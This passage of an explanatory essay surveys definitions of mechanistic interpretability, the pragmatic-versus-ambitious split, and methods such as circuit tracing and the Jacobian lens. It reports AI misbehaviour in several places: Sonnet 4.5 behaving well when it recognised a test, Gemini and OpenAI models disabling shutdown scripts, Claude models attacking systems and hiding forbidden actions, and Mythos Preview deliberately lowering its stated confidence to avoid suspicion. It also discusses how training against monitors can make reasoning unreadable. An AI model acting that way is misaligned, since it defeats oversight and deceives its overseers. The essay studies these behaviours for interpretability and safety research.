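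Causal abstraction's main weakness as a definition is that an account can pass while explaining very little. The formula y = 2·x1 + x2, with no intermediate steps, matches the toy network whenever someone changes only the inputs, which anyone could check without looking inside. At the other extreme, a network also passes as a perfect description of itself. Supporters can reply that the theory is meant to expose false accounts, and that researchers can choose the level of detail they need. But someone who wants to know how a model works will need a further requirement, such as a complete path from input to output, with every step described and tested.

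### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, which means that it traces the complete path from cause to effect.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that includes a method for choosing each next word from the network's predictions and may also include search tools or several models. An explanation of a chatbot's answer that relies on reading its written reasoning is about the system, so this condition excludes it.

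An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. For example, suppose someone claims that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This claim describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases the average distance between them and makes the rod longer. Saying only that all metals expand when heated doesn't meet this condition, and neither does citing a correlation, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks.

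A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could prove wrong. Neural networks are unusually suitable for such tests because researchers can measure and change every value in them exactly.

The probe meets the model-level and falsifiable conditions, but it shows only a correlation between activations and parts of speech. The "Love" vector does not explain the steps between the layer where researchers add it and the output text. The Arabic feature's label also does not explain how the model detects the script or how later steps use the result.

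Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanatory faithfulness, which means that the steps of an explanation must match the activations at each layer. This is stricter than the test Wang and colleagues used on the indirect object circuit, which compares only the outputs of the circuit and the full model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that behavioural faithfulness. For example, one network might compute 2·x1 + x2 by doubling x1 and adding x2, while another adds x1 and x2 and then adds x1 again. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both output 7, but the intermediate value is 6 in the first network and 4 in the second. An explanation of the first network would predict the second's output perfectly but be wrong about how the second computes it.

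They adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activations represent a property:

1. Information: a probe can read the property from the activations.
2. Use: the model performs worse if someone removes that information.
3. Misrepresentation: putting the information into a run where it is false makes the model act as though it were true.

The part-of-speech probe passes only the first test. The experiments on the Arabic feature provide evidence for all three, but the evidence for the third is weaker because the researchers held the feature at its highest observed value instead of inserting an ordinary one. A direction that passes all three tests is still only one part of an explanation.

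The ontic condition is the hardest to apply, because nobody can tell which features are real by inspecting a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply with a version of the "no miracles" argument for science. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an account to be badly wrong if it correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and its proposed representations hold up under interventions.

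Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes a case that weakens this reply. Two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations by qualities that scientists value elsewhere. An explanation should be simple, predict results beyond those it was designed to fit, and be hard to adjust when new evidence contradicts it.

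They also recommend a test called compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. For the modular addition network, a researcher could prove the exact accuracy by running all 12,769 pairs of numbers, without understanding how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees a minimum close to the true accuracy. Researchers don't yet know how to make this work for much larger models.

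### Research strategies and useful results

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defines the field by how researchers work. It recommends using strategies from the life sciences to discover a system's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller functions, look for the parts that carry out each one, test their hypotheses by changing the system and, where possible, rebuild it. Under this definition, whether research is mechanistic depends on whether researchers combine methods systematically and revise their hypotheses as they go, so no single method is mechanistic or non-mechanistic by itself.

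They illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of the image can show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on it. Researchers who investigated the model more systematically found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

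Their main case study is the curve circuit in InceptionV1. They give particular weight to the version that Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt by hand, because a copy built on a mistaken understanding would probably have behaved differently from the original.

This definition includes sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but think it fits their own broader sense of the term. A probe or a steering vector can therefore contribute to mechanistic research without being a mechanistic explanation.

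Some critics doubt that the functions of a neural network can be assigned to separate parts. Kästner and Crook answer that the relevant parts may be spread across many neurons, and that networks can be divisible to different degrees, which researchers can only find out by trying. A more serious problem is that the definition would cover the work of a team that followed all these strategies for years without finding a mechanism. That is a reasonable way to name a field, since an unsuccessful search for a vaccine is still medical research, but it doesn't tell a reader whether a particular paper found anything mechanistic.

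In *EIS II*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that researchers should judge methods by whether they help people design, develop or deploy better models, and that mechanistic methods deserve no special standing. By this standard, a test score, a flaw in the training data and a circuit are all valid insights if they help with that work.

He makes the point with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice carefully analyses the neurons and weights involved and supports her explanation with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model as her explanation suggests, and it begins to classify gorillas as people. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contains few Black people. After the model is retrained on more representative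 data, it mostly works.

The story is invented, so it can't show how often simple methods beat mechanistic ones, and Alice's account failed because it was wrong. Barez and colleagues offer better support for Casper by pointing out that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

Casper also rejects the argument that mechanistic interpretability deserves special attention because it might detect a model that is hiding its goals. He replies that AI can cause serious harm without deception, and that other methods could also help detect deception.

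One reader objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that it can be worthwhile to judge new technologies more gently. This is compatible with Casper's position, because a method's promise is a reason to fund it but does not justify exaggerating its present results. Another reader pointed out that Google's solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla. This prevented the offensive error but left the classifier unable to identify gorillas, so whether it was useful depends on the goal.

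A tool can also be useful without answering every question about a model. A good monitoring tool, for example, may reveal nothing about how the model works. Casper does not claim otherwise, and he considers arguments over definitions fairly unimportant as long as people are clear about what they mean.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to the four results. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because the sources do not discuss these examples.

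| Standard | Indirect object circuit | Part-of-speech probe | "Love" steering vector | Arabic-script feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon | Yes, for part of the task | No | No | One possible part |
| Mutual manipulability | Yes, though backup heads need extra tests | Shows only that activations change with the input | Shows only that changing activations affects the output | Yes |
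| Parts with well-defined causal roles | Yes | No | No, the parts are unknown | Yes, for one part |
| Woodward's interventionism | Yes | No | Yes, for steered text | Yes |
| Causal abstraction | Approximately, where researchers have tested it | No | Only as a one-step account | As one variable in a larger account |
| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable | Doubtful, because gaps remain | No | No | No, because gaps remain |
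| Coordinated study of functional organisation | Yes | As one tool | As one tool | As one tool |
| Usefulness | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal |

The steering vector causes the clearest disagreement. It counts as an explanation under Woodward's standard, which requires that a change make a difference, but not under the new mechanists' standard, which requires identifying the parts that normally produce the behavior. Supporters of the two standards could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether steering explains anything.

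Opinions on the Arabic feature depend on whether finding one part of a mechanism counts as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate sparse autoencoders as moderately good at providing causal-mechanistic explanations and circuits as good. They note that some of an autoencoder's features may have little effect on the model's performance, so researchers need to test a feature's role before treating it as part of a mechanism.

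The probe on its own does not meet any standard that judges a result by its causal or mechanistic content. It qualifies only as a tool in a larger investigation or because it is useful. The broad technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, which includes any description of a model's internals, is therefore wider than any of the philosophical definitions of a mechanism or a cause.

The strictest definition has the opposite problem, because it seems to exclude most of the results that established the field. The accounts of the indirect object circuit and induction heads leave parts of the process unexplained, and the curve circuit covers only the early layers of an image classifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the account of modular addition as an example of explanatory faithfulness, but acknowledge that some other explanations match their models less well layer by layer.

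The best reply is to be more precise about what each result explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow an explanation to cover only some of a model's inputs, and a researcher can similarly narrow the behaviour being explained. The account of induction heads has large gaps as an explanation of how a model continues a text, but it describes every step by which two attention heads find the token that followed an earlier "D". Many of the early results still qualify if their claims are narrowed in this way. The probe does not, because it describes no steps even for a narrower question.

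## Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability: the split over the original goal

By late 2025, "mechanistic interpretability" covered so many kinds of work that people who still wanted to reverse engineer whole networks needed a narrower name for that goal. Some called it "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". People usually contrast it with "pragmatic interpretability", the name Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave its new approach in December 2025.

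In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. They now worked directly on problems they thought people must solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Neel Nanda, the first author, had earlier led the work on modular addition, the most complete early account of a mechanism.

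### A model that recognised the test

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Nanda also opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with it.

Anthropic's existing alignment tests put a model in an invented situation and check whether it does something harmful or dishonest. When Anthropic ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

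Making the tests more realistic would have been hard, partly because the model could recognise text written by another language model. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead used steering, subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations during the tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

This showed that Anthropic could not take the 0% at face value. But the tests were contrived, so the 8% does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The vector also only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, and complete suppression might have given a higher rate.

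The rate could also be too high if the vector contained concepts related to misalignment, and these caused the behaviour in a model that would never have misbehaved otherwise. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they think researchers should check for it. A comparison with random vectors would not rule it out, because random vectors would be unlikely to contain those concepts. The vector might also represent something broader than tests, such as fictional scenarios in general.

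The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5's behaviour can be steered, but it does not explain how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes what it does.

Anthropic later repeated the method on Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the model's operator, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Without knowing how much awareness the intervention removed, nobody can tell whether the model would behave well if it did not suspect a test at all.

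### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team argues that researchers easily fool themselves about whether they have understood something, so they need a task that can prove them wrong. It recommends starting from a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and choosing a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. In the Sonnet case, the goal is to evaluate models that recognise when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that recognition in one model. A proxy is good only if success at it would lead researchers to believe they were closer to the goal.

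The team drew this lesson largely from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features, but it could not say how useful a lower error was. It learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where plain linear probes did better than autoencoders. Autoencoders were also no better than an ordinary steering vector at suppressing evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues still recommend them for finding things in a model that nobody has thought to look for.

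They also advise trying the simplest methods first. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and found that it seemed confused about which of two incompatible instructions to follow. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

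That study didn't use the model's activations. The researchers intervened by changing the prompt, and the result supported the explanation they had formed by reading. It didn't settle the question for other models, because the group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In a study by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The DeepMind team admires this study but notes that the investigators had access to training documents, some of them obviously suspicious, so some successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search.

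The team has another reason to doubt that complete reverse engineering is close. It thinks networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Past successes came from the legible part, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. The team thinks ambitious work should continue as one bet among many.

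### "Is this really mech interp?"

Nanda and colleagues ask whether their own approach is mechanistic interpretability and answer, "We would say no, it is not." They describe it as something broader and consider the name unimportant.

The team's appendix explains the answer by defining the two words separately. "Mechanistic" means researchers use the model's internals, and "interpretability" means they aim to understand the model's behaviour or thinking. The team used to require both and now accepts either.

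| | The aim is to understand the model | The aim is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as the account of modular addition | Steering or monitoring a model |
| Researchers do not use the internals | Reading the chain of thought, as in the shutdown study | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team places the steering of Sonnet 4.5 in the top right of this grid, because Anthropic used the vector mainly for control. The team therefore counts neither the steering nor the shutdown study as mechanistic interpretability, even though its definition is much wider than reverse engineering and would include a probe that someone trained in order to understand a model. People who call all steering mechanistic interpretability use the term more broadly than this team does.

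The grid sorts projects by their purpose, which makes some of them hard to place. For example, Anthropic's researchers controlled the model by subtracting the vector, but they did so to understand whether its good behaviour depended on detecting that it was being tested.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao defines ambitious mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work, and gives two reasons for pursuing it.

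One argument for studying a model's internals is that behaviour alone may not distinguish between competing explanations, for example when a model might be scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt yields a little information, which may be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the whole program as it runs and can find several false assumptions at once.

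The other reason is that future AI may differ greatly from today's models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works cannot predict when the fix will fail, but knowing why it works would give them a better chance of noticing when that reason no longer applies.

A result from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview illustrates the problem with such fixes. When the model took overly aggressive actions on a computer, autoencoder features labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognise that an action was risky and hold back. The labels were accurate but did not show how the features affected the model's decision.

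Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks can give useful feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with the values that its written description predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not hurt the model's performance. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. The weaker tests leave plenty of room to measure progress, but the zero scores show that full understanding is still far away.

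### Circuits in sparse models

The main evidence for progress is OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity. Gao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the right mark, single or double. The circuit they found works in three steps:

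1. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

Gao compares the new circuits with the 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2. That circuit contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

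They also pass a harder test of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text. The 2022 test used averages over similar sentences only, which left the circuit more information it could use.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI built the models it explained to be easy to explain. Gao expected that researchers could extend the method to existing models but had not shown this. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. More modestly, Gao hoped for an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, which could teach researchers how to build the next one.

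One commenter doubted that the goal was coherent, because a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if the person needs to answer only one question at a time, being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Backup attention heads and heads that lower the right answer's score make this difficult. The commenter asked why ambitious researchers should not call their work pragmatic if they settle for answers that are only more reliable.

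The sparse circuits suggest one reason the two camps can disagree about which project to pursue next, even if neither expects perfect understanding. A more complete explanation does better on Gao's tests even when it has no immediate use, but the DeepMind team would ask for evidence that it matters for safety.

### Objections from both sides

In the comments on the DeepMind post, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to its emphasis on choosing work by expected impact. Ngo argued that important scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer tried to solve the central problem. In a later edit, Ngo clarified that this criticism was mainly of other work, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than that work.

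The DeepMind team had already agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many were doing so. It recommended that researchers explore for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then find a task that their discoveries help with. This would protect them from years of unproductive work, though it could end a difficult project just before it succeeded. Examples such as Newton can't settle which approach is better, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

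Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the 2023 paper on representation engineering, thought the change was overdue. He said the failure of the ambitious approach had been entirely foreseeable and blamed its long dominance on a culture of "genius worship". He and Laura Hiscott had already argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that the aim rested on a mistaken assumption. They compared AI models to other complex systems, which scientists rarely explain by starting from the smallest parts. They also argued that a description short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of what a huge model contains. They recommended studying high-level representations and behaviour first.

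This is a strong argument against trying to explain everything in a large model at once. It is a weaker argument against trying to explain a particular behaviour, since a few lines of trigonometry describe how a small transformer adds numbers. It also doesn't explain how someone working only from the top down could have discovered why suppressing the features for security risks made Mythos Preview more aggressive.

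Other critics fear that pragmatic research will combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting. If every project must also beat prompting at some task, a project that teaches researchers a lot about a model but improves no score may be dropped. Researchers could gradually come to recognise only success at the task as progress.

In principle the DeepMind team's rules avoid this, because the task can be a simple prediction, such as what an intervention should do if a hypothesis is right. But Nanda and colleagues' best example of pragmatic work, on Sonnet 4.5, came from Lindsey's team, which relies less on proxy tasks than they recommend. They regard that team as unusually successful, and report that it usually begins by exploring a puzzling behaviour with many methods and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

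### Circuit tracing

Anthropic had continued to look for mechanisms in large models. In March 2025 it published a method called circuit tracing, which it applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its smaller commercial models. The method produces a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output.

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations that it reads, it learns to predict the outputs of the MLPs. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
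2. For one prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features. They keep the attention patterns from the original run and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. With those parts fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple multiplication. If a feature has a value of 2 and the connection has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 3.
4. They keep the largest contributions, group similar features, and test the resulting diagram by changing those features in the original model.

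When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

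Circuit tracing fits the narrow technical sense of mechanistic interpretability because researchers use it to propose a chain of causes and then test it. But the resulting diagram describes a substitute for the model on one prompt. It does not explain why the attention heads attended where they did. Anthropic's researchers also reported that they gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

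Circuit tracing can serve either the ambitious or the pragmatic programme. Gao counts it as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on the largest models, while the DeepMind team would treat it as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders.

### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a different method, the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry measures how much a small increase in one activation changes the model's tendency to produce a particular word later.

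Take an invented layer with two activations and the word "France". At one position in a text, a small increase in the first activation raises the score for "France" by three times that increase, and the second raises it by the same amount as its own increase. The effects are (3, 1). At another position they are (1, −1). The average is

((3, 1) + (1, −1)) / 2 = (2, 0)

The second activation's effect depended on the context and cancelled out, so its weight is 0. If the activations on a new prompt are (1.5, 4), the lens gives "France" a score of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 4 = 3. Researchers calculate this score for every word in the model's vocabulary and look at the highest-scoring words.

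Some positions give very noisy results, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the clusters that produce poor readings. The new version more reliably found the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

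When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens showed "France", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. After they replaced "France" with "China", Claude named China's currency instead.

The reading alone describes the model's internals, so it fits only the broad technical sense. The replacement adds causal evidence that the model uses the concept. It still doesn't show how the earlier layers produced "France" or how the later ones turn it into a currency, which a circuit would have to explain. The lens is also built from the same rates of change as the simplest saliency maps, the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from. But because the lens averages them, it describes the model instead of a single input.

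Anthropic also uses a method called natural language autoencoders, which trains Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary sentences. Its researchers describe the part that writes the sentences as a black box and as "non-mechanistic". They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a sentence, and the sentence may describe something the activation does not contain.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

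On 3 December 2026, a year after the DeepMind post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) recalls that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, and it now concentrated on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

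The change is especially significant because Elhage and colleagues had published the original definition of mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic in 2021. Lindsey justifies it by pointing to new needs, and it does not imply that full understanding is impossible. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had driven those decisions. The team also kept some basic research on how models think and generalise.

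Anthropic and DeepMind gave different reasons for looking inside models. In 2025 the DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worries that written reasoning is becoming less useful for this. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, simple methods that rely on text will miss more of it. That would strengthen the case for studying internals, even for people with no interest in complete reverse engineering.

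### Are neurons legible after all?

Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata argued in an essay that the ambitious goal might be much easier than the field believed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) dates the essay to 15 October. Cammarata had worked on the original curve circuits and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition seemed to explain why. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers, including its author, had misread the evidence. One famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to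 both.

Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had concluded in 2019 that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. As with h2 in the toy network, the information was present, but the network did not use it as they had supposed.

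Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller versions used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

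Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons in language models by what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to others during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

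A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. It found that about 90% of these responses had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer transformer scored 0 for interpretability in 2023.

These figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations researchers count and on what they treat as a single function. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 2023 ratings deliberately covered weak responses as well as strong ones. The InceptionV1 result also comes from a modified network, much like OpenAI's sparse models. The original architecture still produces messy late layers.

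A second Goodfire post offers evidence that depends less on labels. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also predicted when the neurons would respond. If most activations hardly matter, researchers have far fewer to explain.

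*Media Monitor* lists three researchers who were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it barely changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how important combinations of neurons were.

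Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher could label every hidden value in the toy network correctly and still not know that the output ignores h2. In 2022, Olah called finding the variables the central task of reverse engineering. If Cammarata is right, that task is much closer to complete than most people thought, but researchers still have to work out what the network does with the variables.

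### Old promises in the new sense

Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps help people anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist. testingthewaters judges Goodfire's results against these hopes. Researchers label a neuron based on the texts on which they have seen it respond. A label that is accurate on ordinary text may therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, and the 2021 hopes concerned unexpected behaviour in such situations.

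The promise to detect deception has changed in a similar way. Anthropic now writes that putting a model's inner workings into plain language makes dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In a supporting case from its tests of Mythos Preview, the model came across the answers to a test by accident. According to a second AI system, trained to describe activations in words, the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence because too much confidence would look suspicious. The model then gave the right answer with low confidence.

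That is a success for the newer kind of interpretability, and it did not require explaining the mechanism. But it does not meet the original goal. This matters most when a monitor finds nothing, because it may have missed an unfamiliar kind of deception.

Developers who penalise a model during training whenever a monitor flags dishonest reasoning may teach it to reason in a form that the monitor cannot read. One supporter of Gao's position thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and hopes that a deeper understanding would let developers find and correct the cause of the dishonest reasoning instead. No one yet understands a leading model completely enough to test that hope.
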